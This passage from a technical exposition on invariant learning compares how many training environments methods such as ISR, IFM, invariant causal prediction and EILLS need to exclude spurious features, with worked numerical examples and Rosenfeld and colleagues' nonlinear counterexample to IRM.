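| IFM | Invariant class covariances are fixed; spurious ones have an independent random part | Class covariances after projection | About $\log d_s$ |

### ISR-Mean

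Write the linear mixing as $x=M_cz_c+M_sz_e$, where the matrix $M_c$ multiplies the invariant features and $M_s$ the spurious ones. ISR-Mean takes the examples of one class, say $y=1$, and averages the inputs in each environment. The average is $\bar x_e=M_c\mu_c+M_s\mu_e$, so subtracting one environment's average from another's cancels the invariant part:

$$\bar x_e-\bar x_{e'}=M_s(\mu_e-\mu_{e'}).$$

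The method then applies principal component analysis to the $E$ averages to find the directions in which they vary. The averages do not vary along directions with eigenvalue zero. If the spurious means differ in all $d_s$ directions, there are exactly $d_c$ directions with eigenvalue zero, all orthogonal to the columns of $M_s$. Projecting the input onto these directions therefore leaves a function of $z_c$ alone, and ERM on the projected data gives the optimal invariant predictor.

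The averages of $E$ environments differ in at most $E-1$ directions, so ISR-Mean needs $d_s+1$ environments. This is hardly fewer than IRM needs, but ISR-Mean has no condition on the variances. In the earlier example with one spurious feature and two environments, unequal variances led IRM to a spurious predictor, but ISR-Mean removes the feature because its mean moves from 3 to 2. Wang and colleagues also point out that ISR-Mean, unlike IRM, cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, because it is an eigenvalue computation followed by a convex fit.

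With too few environments, it fails just as IRM does. If the training means are $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, their only difference is $(2,-1)$. Removing that direction leaves $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, the spurious direction IRM kept, and the fitted classifier is the same as IRM's.

### ISR-Cov

ISR-Cov compares class covariances. In the Gaussian latent model, the covariance of the inputs in one class is $\sigma_c^2M_cM_c^\top+\sigma_e^2M_sM_s^\top$, so for two environments the difference is

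$$\Sigma_1-\Sigma_2=(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)\,M_sM_s^\top.$$

If $\sigma_1\neq\sigma_2$, this matrix has exactly $d_s$ nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the means are. The remaining $d_c$ eigenvectors define the projection, and ERM then fits a predictor to the projected data. Two environments are therefore enough for any $d_s$, and no method could work with fewer.

Suppose there are one invariant and two spurious features, and the input is the features themselves. Suppose also that the class covariances are $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,1)$ in the first environment and $\mathrm{diag}(1,4,4)$ in the second. Subtracting the first from the second gives $\mathrm{diag}(0,3,3)$. The only zero eigenvalue belongs to the first coordinate, so ISR-Cov keeps the invariant feature and discards the spurious ones. IRM would not discard them with the same data. If the spurious means are again $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the spurious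 direction $(1,8)/\sqrt{65}$ has a best coefficient of about 0.496 in both environments, so it satisfies the IRM constraint.

If the second covariance is instead $\mathrm{diag}(1,4,1)$, the difference is $\mathrm{diag}(0,3,0)$, which has two zero eigenvalues, one for the invariant feature and one for the second spurious feature. If ISR-Cov keeps both directions, the classifier can use the spurious feature. If it is set to keep only one, the eigenvalues don't determine which one is invariant, because every mixture of the two also has eigenvalue zero.

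The theorem excludes this case by assuming that all spurious features in an environment have the same variance. This assumption matters most, because a change in one spurious variance then implies a change in all of them. In the hospital example, a hospital whose scanner produced noisier images would also have more variable paperwork.

The mean of the second spurious feature moves from 0 to 1, so the mean difference $(2,-1)$ and the covariance difference together expose both spurious directions. If that feature instead had mean 2 and variance 1 in both environments, comparing the environments could not distinguish it from an invariant feature. A classifier that used it would be more accurate in training but would fail if the feature's mean changed sign.

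*SplitJEPA* (2026) states the same limit for a method that separates changing from unchanging content in learned representations. In its robotics example, viewpoint and lighting always change together in a fixed linear combination, so some other combination of the two never changes. The method cannot distinguish that combination from invariant content.

### More classes, and regression

With $k$ classes, each environment supplies $k$ class means instead of one. ISR-Multiclass runs the ISR-Mean analysis separately for each class and pools the resulting spurious directions, up to $E-1$ per class. It finds the whole spurious space if $k(E-1)\ge d_s$, which is equivalent to $E\ge\lceil d_s/k\rceil+1$. For 100 spurious dimensions, this means 11 environments with 10 classes, or two with 100 classes.

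By this formula, a problem with two classes should need only about half as many environments as ISR-Mean does. This reduction doesn't occur in the Gaussian latent model because its two class means are $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$, so the second class repeats the information in the first. Wang and colleagues drop this symmetry and instead require the spurious means of all classes and environments together to span $\min(kE,d_s)$ dimensions.

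That condition is slightly too weak. Suppose one class has means $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in two environments, and the other class has their negatives. These means span the plane, so the formula gives two environments as enough. But the differences between environments lie along $(2,-1)$ in both classes, so one spurious direction remains. The proof requires these within-class differences to span the spurious space. A new camera that shifts the images of every class by the same amount therefore exposes only one direction, however many classes there are.

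Regression has no classes, so ISR-Regression compares each environment's average input. Its data model differs from the one for classification. The invariant features have the same normal distribution in every environment, the target is $y=w^\top z_c+b$, and the spurious features are $z_e=W_ez_c+b_e$, where the matrix $W_e$ and vector $b_e$ depend on the environment. The method needs $d_s+1$ environments.

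This guarantee is less useful than it looks, because with unlimited data ordinary ERM would almost always need only two environments. The target has no noise, so the invariant predictor has zero loss. A predictor that puts weights $v$ on the spurious features can match that loss in two environments only if $v^\top(W_1-W_2)=0$. Since the model has no more spurious than invariant features, this forces $v=0$ for almost all choices of the two matrices.

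### Iterative feature matching

Chen and colleagues replace the single spurious variance with a full covariance matrix that is partly random:

$$\Sigma_e=\bar\Sigma_e+G_eG_e^\top.$$

Here $\bar\Sigma_e$ may be any covariance matrix of bounded size, even one chosen by an adversary, and $G_e$ is a $d_s\times d_s$ matrix with independent standard normal entries. The random part makes it very unlikely that many spurious directions behave alike in several environments. Computer scientists often use this kind of assumption, known as smoothed analysis, to exclude worst cases that depend on an exact coincidence. The mean and covariance of the invariant features stay fixed, as before.

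IFM works in rounds:

1. Choose a small group of environments at random.
2. Find the largest set of orthogonal directions on which the projected inputs have the same covariance, given the label, in every environment of the group.
3. Project the data onto these directions and discard the rest.
4. Repeat with a new group until only $d_c$ dimensions remain, then fit a classifier by ERM.

The invariant features match in every group, so looking for the largest set of matching features ensures that they are kept. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. If there are 32 at the start, at most 16, 8, 4, 2 and then 0 remain after successive rounds, so removing them all takes five rounds. If there are 1,000, it takes ten.

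A single round of matching is not enough because matching is a weaker test than subtracting covariances. Suppose two environments have covariances $\mathrm{diag}(1,4,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,1,4)$, where the last two features are spurious. The sum of the two spurious features, divided by $\sqrt2$, has variance 2.5 in both environments, so it passes the matching test. ISR-Cov would remove both spurious features, because the difference between the covariances, $\mathrm{diag}(0,3,-3)$, has only one zero eigenvalue.

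A direction that passes by such a coincidence fits the environments in its own group. The next group wasn't used to select it and has independent random covariances, so the coincidence is unlikely to recur. Matching all the environments at once loses this advantage, because the search is then for a direction that fits them all. Chen and colleagues estimate from a rough count of equations and unknowns that joint matching needs more than $d/d_c$ environments, where $d$ is the total number of dimensions. That is about 12 for 3 invariant and 32 spurious features. But with a single invariant feature it is more than $d$, which is no better than IRM.

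The theorem gives $O(\log d_s)$ rounds, with a failure probability that shrinks exponentially as $d_s$ grows. The paper also gives the total number of environments as $O(\log d_s)$, but this treats the number per round as constant and ignores logarithmic factors. The lemma behind the theorem uses a number per round that grows with $\log d_s$, so the proven total is closer to $(\log d_s)^2$, which still grows far more slowly than $d_s$. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem does not determine how many hospitals a problem with 100 spurious dimensions would need.

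Two environments are also enough in this model. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that takes the difference between two class covariances, much as ISR-Cov does. The random part ensures that the difference involves every spurious direction. But they call the algorithm "extremely brittle" because it relies on details of the data model, such as Gaussian features, and does not carry over to other settings.

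The criticism applies to ISR-Cov too, mainly because it assumes linear mixing. Its Gaussian assumption is less restrictive, since subtraction exposes the spurious directions for any distribution with these covariances, and the Gaussian form matters only for the final classifier. Feature matching, by contrast, is already common in neural networks. The popular method CORAL, for example, penalizes differences in feature covariance between environments during training. The theorem was meant to explain why such methods might work, and $\log d_s$ is not a lower bound on the number of environments needed.

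### ERM and IRM in the same model

Chen and colleagues show that ERM and IRM still fail when $E\le d_s$, even with random covariances.

The result for ERM concerns classifiers that are too accurate in training. Let $\sigma_c$ be the standard deviation of the invariant features and $\sigma_s$ that of the non-random part of the spurious ones. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Any linear classifier whose accuracy is at least

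$$F\!\left(\frac{2\|\mu_c\|}{\min(\sigma_c,\sigma_s)}\right)$$

in all the training environments is wrong at least half the time when the spurious means reverse. With an invariant mean of 1 and unit standard deviations, the threshold is 97.7%, whereas the invariant feature alone gives 84.1%. A classifier above the threshold must get more than half of its signal from spurious features, so reversing them outweighs what the invariant features contribute.

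The theorem assumes $E\le d_s$, but its proof never uses the number of environments, so the result holds for any number as long as such an accurate classifier exists. Whether ERM finds one depends on how strong the spurious features are. Chen and colleagues argue that these features will often be strong because there are so many of them.

For IRM, they prove that if $E\le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, there is a nonzero vector $u$ with

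$$u^\top\Sigma_eu=u^\top\mu_e\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

The feature $u^\top z_e$ then has the same best coefficient in every environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. Each equation describes the surface of an ellipsoid through the origin. In $d_s$ dimensions, $d_s$ such surfaces generally meet in an even number of points. The origin is one of these points, so there must be at least one other.

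With unit variances and means $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the two surfaces are circles. They meet at the origin and at $(0.4,0.8)$, which lies in the direction $(1,2)$ seen earlier.

Adding such a feature to the invariant features keeps the predictor feasible and lowers its training loss, as in the Gaussian latent model, so IRM never returns the optimal invariant predictor in this case. Chen and colleagues conclude only that IRM can prefer such a feature.

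### If the invariant features shift as well

IRM requires only that the label depend on the invariant features in the same way in every environment. The methods that need fewer environments also require those features to have the same distribution within each class across environments, or at least the same mean or covariance. This extra assumption is often false. For example, two hospitals may see the same disease at different stages. Patients with the same diagnosis would then have different symptoms at the two hospitals, even if a given set of symptoms makes the diagnosis equally likely at both.

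Suppose the invariant feature in the ISR-Cov example instead has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 5 and variance 5 in the second. Its best coefficient is twice the mean divided by the variance, which is 2 in both environments, so the feature is still invariant in IRM's sense. If the spurious variances again rise from 1 to 4, the covariance difference is $\mathrm{diag}(4,3,3)$. ISR-Cov keeps the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, so it discards the invariant feature and keeps a spurious one. ISR-Mean would also treat the invariant feature as spurious, because its mean changes.

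ISR-Regression compares averages over all the data, which makes it sensitive to an even simpler change. If one hospital's patients are older than another's, the method treats age as spurious even when age has the same relation to the outcome in both hospitals.

These theorems also assume that invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated within each class, or, for regression, that they depend on each other in a particular way. Smaller violations of this assumption cause smaller errors. For example, with one feature of each kind, if the spurious variance rises from 1 to 4 between two environments and the covariance between the features rises from 0 to 0.5, ISR-Cov keeps the direction $(0.99,-0.16)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The predictor then partly uses the spurious feature.

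### If the number of invariant dimensions is unknown

ISR-Mean, ISR-Cov and IFM all require the number of dimensions to keep as an input. With unlimited data and a correct model, an analyst could determine this number from the results. For ISR-Cov it equals the number of zero eigenvalues, and for IFM it is the dimension at which further rounds remove nothing more.

With ISR-Mean, it is harder to tell whether there are enough environments. The averages of $E$ environments can differ in at most $E-1$ directions, and if they differ in all of them, there may be more spurious directions left to find. The first sign that all $d_s$ have been found comes when an extra environment adds no new direction, which takes $d_s+2$ environments in total. When $E\le d_s$, Wang and colleagues recommend removing only the directions in which the averages visibly vary. Keeping an arbitrary $d_c$ of the other directions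 could discard invariant features.

On real data, the number of spurious dimensions, $d_s$, has to be guessed. Wang and colleagues (2022) used three benchmarks with two environments each. They set $d_s=1$ for ISR-Mean, because two averages can expose at most one spurious dimension, and tuned $d_s$ for ISR-Cov. Too small a value leaves spurious features in, and too large a value removes invariant ones. Choosing the value by accuracy on data like the training data would favour keeping the spurious features, so tuning needs some examples in which the spurious correlation fails.

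Sampling noise makes the count even harder, because estimates of zero eigenvalues are no longer exactly zero. If the two spurious variances are close, the noise can hide the difference between them. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing many pairs of environments and averaging the resulting subspaces.

Two environments may be enough in theory, but each must also contain enough examples to estimate a whole covariance matrix. In Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs in which the background is spurious, only 56 training images show waterbirds on land. A covariance matrix estimated from 56 examples has rank at most 55, but the network's features have 2,048 dimensions. Wang and colleagues typically reduced the number of dimensions before applying their methods.

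### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not removed the need for change in every spurious direction. Zhou and colleagues (2026) also assume that the invariant features have the same distribution in all environments. Once the environments differ enough in every spurious direction, the best achievable squared error in estimating the invariant directions is proportional to

$$\frac{d_c(d-d_c)}{nE},$$

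where $n$ is the number of examples per environment. Only the total number of examples, $nE$, matters at that point, so a further environment is worth no more than the same amount of data from the existing ones.

Zheng describes other recent results in which a few environments suffice if each has plenty of data and the shifts between them are large.

When there are few environments, a method can also report that the answer is ambiguous. The Bayesian method of Wu and colleagues (2025) assigns a probability to each subset of the measured features instead of selecting one. In simulations with two features and 200 examples per environment, the method split the probability between the first feature alone and both features together when it had two environments, because both subsets were invariant across them. Adding a third environment left only one of these subsets.

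## Does it help if the candidate features are observed directly?

When the learner observes the candidate features directly, two environments can be enough, because it chooses among subsets of variables instead of among all directions in a space. In the earlier example with spurious means $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, IRM could merge the two spurious features into the direction $(1,2)/\sqrt5$, which passed its constraint. A learner that can only keep or drop each feature can't merge them. The best coefficient on the first spurious feature is 4 in one environment and 0 in the other, and on the second it is 0 and 2, so every subset that contains either feature fails.

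This saving depends on which variables the environments change, and finding the right subset can take an enormous amount of computation.

### Testing every subset

Let $X_1,\dots,X_p$ be the candidate variables. Invariant causal prediction assumes that some subset $S^*$ satisfies

$$Y=\mu+\sum_{j\in S^*}\gamma_jX_j+\varepsilon$$

with the same coefficients and the same distribution of the noise $\varepsilon$ in every environment. The noise must also be independent of the variables in $S^*$. Peters and colleagues show that the direct causes of $Y$ form such a subset if the system is linear, no hidden variable affects both $Y$ and its causes, and the environments do not act on $Y$ itself. The method has two steps:

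1. For each subset, regress $Y$ on its variables and test, at significance level $\alpha$, whether the coefficients and the residuals' distribution are the same in all environments.
2. Return the variables that belong to every subset that passes.

The result $\hat S$ has a simple guarantee:

$$P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge1-\alpha.$$

The true subset $S^*$ passes the test with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and when it does, the intersection of the accepted subsets contains only variables in $S^*$. This guarantee holds for any number of environments and needs no correction for testing $2^p$ subsets. With $\alpha=0.05$, the method wrongly identifies a spurious variable as a cause at most 5% of the time, even with two hospitals and 100 spurious variables.

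Too few environments instead make the returned set too small. With one environment, the empty subset passes, so the method returns nothing. Peters and colleagues applied the method to 13 attributes of 4,739 American school pupils to find causes of completing a college degree. The two environments were pupils living near a four-year college and pupils living farther away. Of the 8,192 subsets, 1,565 passed, and the method found significant effects only for test scores and having a father without a college degree.

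An incomplete list of causes contains no spurious features, but a predictor based on it may not be invariant. If $Y$ has two causes whose correlation differs between environments, a regression on only one of them picks up part of the other's effect, and the size of that part varies between environments.

The noise assumption can also fail. In the small regression that Arjovsky and colleagues used to motivate IRM, the noise in $Y$ has a different variance in each environment, so the residuals differ even for the true cause. Every subset therefore fails, and the method returns no features.

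### How many environments identify all the causes

The identification theorem of Peters and colleagues concerns linear Gaussian systems with unlimited data, where one environment is free of interventions. The method returns exactly the direct causes of $Y$ if any one of these conditions holds:

- For each candidate variable, some environment sets that variable alone to a fixed value different from its usual mean.
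- For each candidate variable, some environment changes the noise of that variable alone, by rescaling or shifting it.
- One further environment changes the noise of all the candidate variables at once, through independent random factors or shifts with continuous distributions.

Changing one variable at a time takes $p+1$ environments, while changing all the variables at once takes two. With 10 causes and 100 spurious variables, changing one at a time takes 111 environments, slightly more than the 101 or 102 that IRM needs for hidden features.

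In the proof, if a subset passes with the wrong coefficients, its residual is the noise in $Y$ plus a weighted sum of some candidate variables. The variable furthest downstream in that sum affects none of the others, so an environment that changes only this variable changes only one term. The residual's distribution then changes and the subset fails. Nobody knows in advance which variable this will be, so one-at-a-time interventions have to cover every candidate, while an environment that changes all of them is certain to include it.

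The condition on the fixed value rules out some coincidences. For example, suppose $Y=X_1+X_2$ plus noise and $X_2=-X_1$ plus noise, where $X_1$ and the noise in $X_2$ have the same distribution with mean zero. Setting either $X_1$ or $X_2$ to zero leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged, so the empty subset passes in all three environments.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so fewer interventions may be enough. Much depends on the choice of intervention, as shown by a system with three candidate variables in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025). The variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$ and $X_3$. In the first environment, $X_1$ has variance 1, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance 1, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ are each $\tfrac23Y$ plus separate noise of variance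 $\tfrac19$.

The second environment can differ in up to three ways. The variance of $X_1$ can rise to 4, $X_2$ can become $\tfrac12Y$ plus noise of variance $\tfrac12$, and $X_3$ can become $\tfrac14Y$ plus noise of variance $\tfrac78$. Gu and colleagues use the case where $X_2$ and $X_3$ change. The table adds three other cases.

| Changed in environment 2 | Subsets that pass | Intersection | Most accurate subset that passes |
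|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_1,X_2\}$, $\{X_1,X_3\}$, $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1,X_2,X_3\}$ |
| $X_2$ | empty, $\{X_1\}$, $\{X_3\}$, $\{X_1,X_3\}$ | empty | $\{X_1,X_3\}$ |
| $X_2$ and $X_3$ | empty, $\{X_1\}$ | empty | $\{X_1\}$ |
| $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ | $\{X_1\}$ |

Invariant causal prediction returns the intersection of all subsets that pass its invariance test, so it finds the cause, $X_1$, whenever $X_1$ changes between environments. If only $X_2$ and $X_3$ change, the distribution of $Y$ stays the same, so the empty set passes and the method returns nothing, however much data there is. Making $\{X_1\}$ the only subset that passes takes four environments if each intervention changes one variable, but two if a single intervention changes all three.

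### Keeping the most accurate invariant subset

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, avoid the empty answers by choosing the most accurate invariant subset instead of the intersection. Their estimator, EILLS, minimizes

$$\sum_e\mathbb{E}_e(Y-\beta^\top X)^2+\gamma\sum_{j:\,\beta_j\ne0}\ \sum_e\Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)X_j\big]\Big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero when the prediction error is uncorrelated with every selected variable in every environment. This is the IRM constraint for squared loss when the featurizer can only select variables.

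A variable is spurious here if it is correlated with the noise in $Y$ on average over the environments. The identification condition requires that, for every subset containing a spurious variable, the best coefficients differ between at least two environments. If it holds, the true coefficients are the unique minimizer for large enough $\gamma$. The condition sets no minimum number of environments beyond two. It is also close to the weakest possible, since if it fails with Gaussian data, two subsets both predict $Y$ invariantly, and we can't tell which is right from the average of $Y$ given either one.

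The required $\gamma$ depends on the strength of the spurious correlations relative to how much they vary. In the cow and camel problem, Fan and colleagues expect a moderate $\gamma$ to be enough if 90% of the animals stand on their usual background in one environment and 60% in the other. If the shares are 90% and 89%, $\gamma$ has to be much larger, and the method needs more data.

The last column of the table shows what EILLS returns in the three-variable example. EILLS finds the cause when both $X_2$ and $X_3$ change, while invariant causal prediction returns nothing. But if only $X_1$ changes, EILLS keeps both spurious variables, because the data don't show that they are unstable. Fan and colleagues describe their identification condition as weaker than that of invariant causal prediction, but it is not weaker in this case.

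EILLS can also fail by coincidence. Suppose $X_1$ has variance $\tfrac12$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\tfrac12$, and $X_2$ is $sY$ plus noise of variance 1. The best coefficient on $X_2$ alone is $s/(s^2+1)$, which is 0.4 in both environments if $s=\tfrac12$ in one and $s=2$ in the other. $X_2$ alone then passes the invariance check, and its average squared error is 0.5, the same as for $X_1$ alone. Invariant causal prediction would reject $X_2$ because its residual variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Comparing the residuals helps here, but it hurts when the noise in $Y$ itself changes.

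Fan and colleagues also ran a simulation with 12 candidate variables, three of them causes, and two environments. With 200 examples per environment, EILLS's coefficients had a squared error of about 0.1, while the error of ordinary regression on the pooled data stayed near 4 at every sample size. Invariant causal prediction still missed causes with 1,000 examples per environment.

### The cost of the search

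Both methods search through subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Thirteen variables have 8,192 subsets, but 100 have about $10^{30}$.

Peters and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One is to assume a maximum number of causes. If at most three of 100 variables are causes, only 166,751 subsets need testing. The other is to narrow the candidates first by ordinary regression, which is safe only if the regression keeps all the causes. They used both on yeast, reducing thousands of genes to ten candidates per target and testing subsets of up to three. Their two environments were normal yeast and a pool of strains that each lacked one gene. The main version of the method produced eight cause-and-effect pairs that they could check by experiment. Six were correct, whereas random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

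Gu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset of the variables has the same nonzero coefficients in two environments whose covariances are known exactly. An algorithm that always decided this in time polynomial in the number of variables would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in the class NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false statements, and the question is whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one statement true in every clause. Each of the seven ways to satisfy a clause becomes a candidate variable, and the proof adds one more, so a puzzle with 100 clauses becomes a problem with 701 variables. In the first environment, the variables are uncorrelated and the best coefficient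 on every selected variable is 1. The covariances in the second environment allow the same coefficients only if the subset contains exactly one variable per clause and no two of them contradict each other. Each invariant subset therefore corresponds to one solution of the puzzle.

More data would not help, because the covariances are already exact. The problem also stays hard when the identification condition holds, so two environments can determine the answer without giving any fast way to find it. If the conjecture is true, then for any fixed $\epsilon>0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even an approximate answer within a relative squared error of $p^{-\epsilon}$ of an invariant predictor.

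This is a worst-case result about data built from logic puzzles, and hospital data may well be easier. Fan and colleagues report that gradient descent on a smoothed version of their objective worked in simulations with 70 variables, but they have no guarantee that it finds the minimum.

### What can be computed efficiently

Gu and colleagues propose a method that is fast when small subsets are informative enough. For each variable $X_j$, it looks at the subsets of at most $k$ variables that contain $X_j$, and measures how much the best predictions from each subset vary between environments. The smallest variation found becomes a weight $w_j$ in

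$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{2E}\sum_e\mathbb{E}_e(Y-\beta^\top X)^2+\gamma\sum_jw_j|\beta_j|.$$

This problem is convex, so standard software solves it quickly. With $k=2$ and 100 variables, computing the weights takes 5,050 small subsets.

If every cause belongs to an invariant subset of at most $k$ variables, all the causes have a penalty weight of zero. Under the same identification condition as EILLS, a large enough $\gamma$ then recovers the true coefficients. For $k=1$, the causes all have zero weight if they are uncorrelated with each other in every environment. If two causes are correlated and the correlation changes between environments, each may look unstable alone, and $k=1$ would then penalize both.

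In the three-variable example where $X_2$ and $X_3$ change, the weights for $k=1$ are 0, 1/6 and 5/12. (Gu and colleagues print 1/4 for the last weight, but their equations give 5/12.) The table shows the solution for three values of $\gamma$. The last column gives the squared error in a new environment where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are pure noise of variance 1.

| $\gamma$ | Coefficients on $X_1,X_2,X_3$ | Error in training | Error in the new environment |
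|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43, 0.75, 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 0.63, 0.63, 0 | 0.53 | 1.53 |
| 3.5 or more | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The intermediate solutions are useful if the spurious relations are likely to weaken but not disappear. They also have a robustness guarantee that holds even when the method cannot identify the causes. For any $\gamma$, the solution minimizes the worst-case squared error, measured relative to always predicting zero, over all distributions in which the covariance of each $X_j$ with $Y$ is within $\gamma w_j$ of its training average. In the example, $\gamma=1$ covers exactly the range of covariances seen in the two training environments, and $\gamma=3.5$ covers one 3.5 times as wide. Anchor regression gives a related guarantee for shifts of bounded size.

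The guarantee applies only if the covariances among the candidate variables stay fixed at their training averages, which is a serious restriction. In the example, changing how $X_2$ depends on $Y$ would normally also change the covariance between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

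## Why can a nonlinear model pass every training environment and still rely on spurious features?

A nonlinear model can ignore the spurious features on inputs like those in the training environments and use them on all other inputs. A linear featurizer can't, because it gives each spurious direction the same weight everywhere. If it ignores a direction in training, it also ignores it in every new environment, which is why $d_s+1$ or $d_s+2$ environments are enough in the linear Gaussian model. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a nonlinear predictor that almost satisfies the IRM constraint in any number of training environments but fails in environments that differ enough from them.

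### The construction

The theorem uses the Gaussian latent model but no longer requires the mixing function to be linear. A flexible enough featurizer can still recover $z_c$ and $z_e$. To keep the formulas short, we set the spurious variance to 1 in every environment, although the full theorem allows other values.

The spurious features in each environment have two centres, $\mu_e$ for positive examples and $-\mu_e$ for negative ones. In high dimensions, almost all training points lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_s}$ from their centre. Now choose a number $\epsilon>1$, put a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_s}$ around each of the $2E$ centres, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the region that the balls cover together. The featurizer is

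$$\Phi_\epsilon(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0) & \text{if } z_e\in\mathcal{B},\\ (z_c,\,z_e) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier gives the invariant features the weights $\beta_c$ of the optimal invariant predictor. It gives the spurious features the weights $\beta_{\text{ERM}}$ that minimize the average training loss when all the features are available. Inside the balls, the spurious features' weights multiply zeros, so the output exactly matches that of the optimal invariant predictor. Outside them, it matches that of the ERM-optimal linear classifier on the latent features.

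The squared distance from a training point to its centre is a sum of $d_s$ squared standard normal variables. The probability that a point lies outside the balls is therefore at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_s}{8}\min\{\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2\}\Big).$$

For $d_s=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, this is $e^{-12.5}$, so the model differs from the optimal invariant predictor on at most about 4 in a million training points. The exact probability that a point falls outside its own ball is much lower, about 1 in 85 million, so a training set of a million examples would probably contain no such point.

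### Why the penalty almost vanishes

For each environment, the gradient in the invariance penalty is the average of the features multiplied by the error in the predicted probability. Inside the balls the spurious features are zero and contribute nothing. The invariant features contribute nothing there either, because their weights are already optimal. Only the points outside the balls remain, and their contribution is at most their probability times the typical size of $z_e$. Squaring it gives a penalty of order

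$$p_\epsilon^2\Big(c_\epsilon d_s+\tfrac1E\sum_e\|\mu_e\|^2\Big),$$

where $c_\epsilon$ depends only on $\epsilon$. (The proof treats the gradient for the invariant features as zero everywhere. Outside the balls it need not be, but it is also of order $p_\epsilon$.) In the example, if the spurious means have length 10, the squared gradient is below $10^{-8}$ in every environment.

The penalty shrinks with the square of the probability that a point falls outside the balls, while the reduction in training loss from using spurious features there shrinks only in proportion to that probability. So for any fixed penalty weight $\lambda$, the constructed predictor will often have a lower penalized loss than the optimal invariant predictor once $d_s$ is large enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the number of samples needed to distinguish the two predictors would be exponential in $d_s$.

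Other objectives, such as risk extrapolation, also fail to exclude this predictor. It differs from the optimal invariant predictor on at most a fraction $p_\epsilon$ of the data, so the variance of its error rate between environments is at most $p_\epsilon^2/4$, or about $3.5\times10^{-12}$ in the example.

### What happens in a new environment

Suppose the spurious mean of a new environment is at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ away from every training centre $\pm\mu_e$, for some $\delta>0$, and its variance is again 1. The constructed predictor then agrees with the ERM-optimal one on all but a fraction

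$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the inputs. With 10 training environments and $\delta=3$, the required distance is about 44 units and $q$ is about 0.0005. The model therefore behaves like ERM on more than 99.9% of inputs.

The distance of 44 units is sufficient but far from necessary. The proof projects the new data onto the line between two centres and uses a variance of $d_s$ for the projection, but the correct variance is 1. With that correction, the same argument gives the same $q$ at about 18 units. Spread evenly over 100 coordinates, 18 units is a shift of only 1.8 standard deviations in each.

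Even a new environment of the same kind as the training ones can be far enough away for the model to use spurious features on most inputs. Suppose the training means and the new mean are independent draws from one normal distribution with variance 1 in every coordinate. The difference between a new point and a training centre then has variance 3 in every coordinate, and the probability that the point lies in that centre's ball is at most about 0.4%. There are 20 balls, so more than 91% of the new points lie outside all of them, and the model uses spurious features on those points. If the spurious correlations in the new environment resemble the training ones, the model's accuracy will still be high, and nobody will notice that it relies on them.

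### When the error exceeds 97.5%

Agreement with ERM does harm when the spurious correlations reverse. The last part of the theorem gives a condition under which the predictor is almost always wrong. It assumes that the training environments are similar enough for the pooled weights to work in each of them. Formally, for some $\gamma$ below 1,

$$\beta_{\text{ERM}}^\top\mu_e\ge2(1-\gamma)\|\mu_e\|^2\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

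Let the new mean be a reversed mixture of the training means, $\mu_{\text{new}}=-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$. (The proof needs the weights $\alpha_e$ to be nonnegative.) If the new mean is also far enough from the training centres, the error rate exceeds $0.975-q$ whenever

$$\sum_e\alpha_e\|\mu_e\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\text{ERM}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\beta_0=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ measures class imbalance, and $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of the ERM classifier's log-odds within a class. When the inequality holds, the reversed spurious features outweigh the invariant ones enough to put the average output two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero.

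This condition is not hard to satisfy. One example has 10 training means of squared length 100, with an inner product of 50 between each pair, one invariant feature with mean and variance 1, and balanced classes. The weights $\beta_{\text{ERM}}$ are twice the average training mean, $\gamma$ is 0.45 and $\sigma_{\text{ERM}}$ is about 15. The right-hand side is 29, so mixture weights that sum to 0.3 are enough.

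The distance condition is more restrictive. If a new environment exactly reverses one of the training environments, its positive examples fall where the training environment's negative examples were, and vice versa. Both places are inside the balls, so the constructed predictor ignores the spurious features and makes no extra errors. The informal version of the theorem, that accuracy is almost zero when correlations reverse, omits this exception.

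In the example, a new mean that points opposite to the average training mean and is 3.3 times as long lies 18 units from the nearest centre. The predictor is then wrong more than 99.9% of the time. Reversing the average mean without lengthening it also puts the environment far enough away for the predictor to fail, if the environment also moves 17 units in the 90 directions where none of the ten training means has any component. This extra movement doesn't affect the ERM classifier's output.

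### Why more environments barely help

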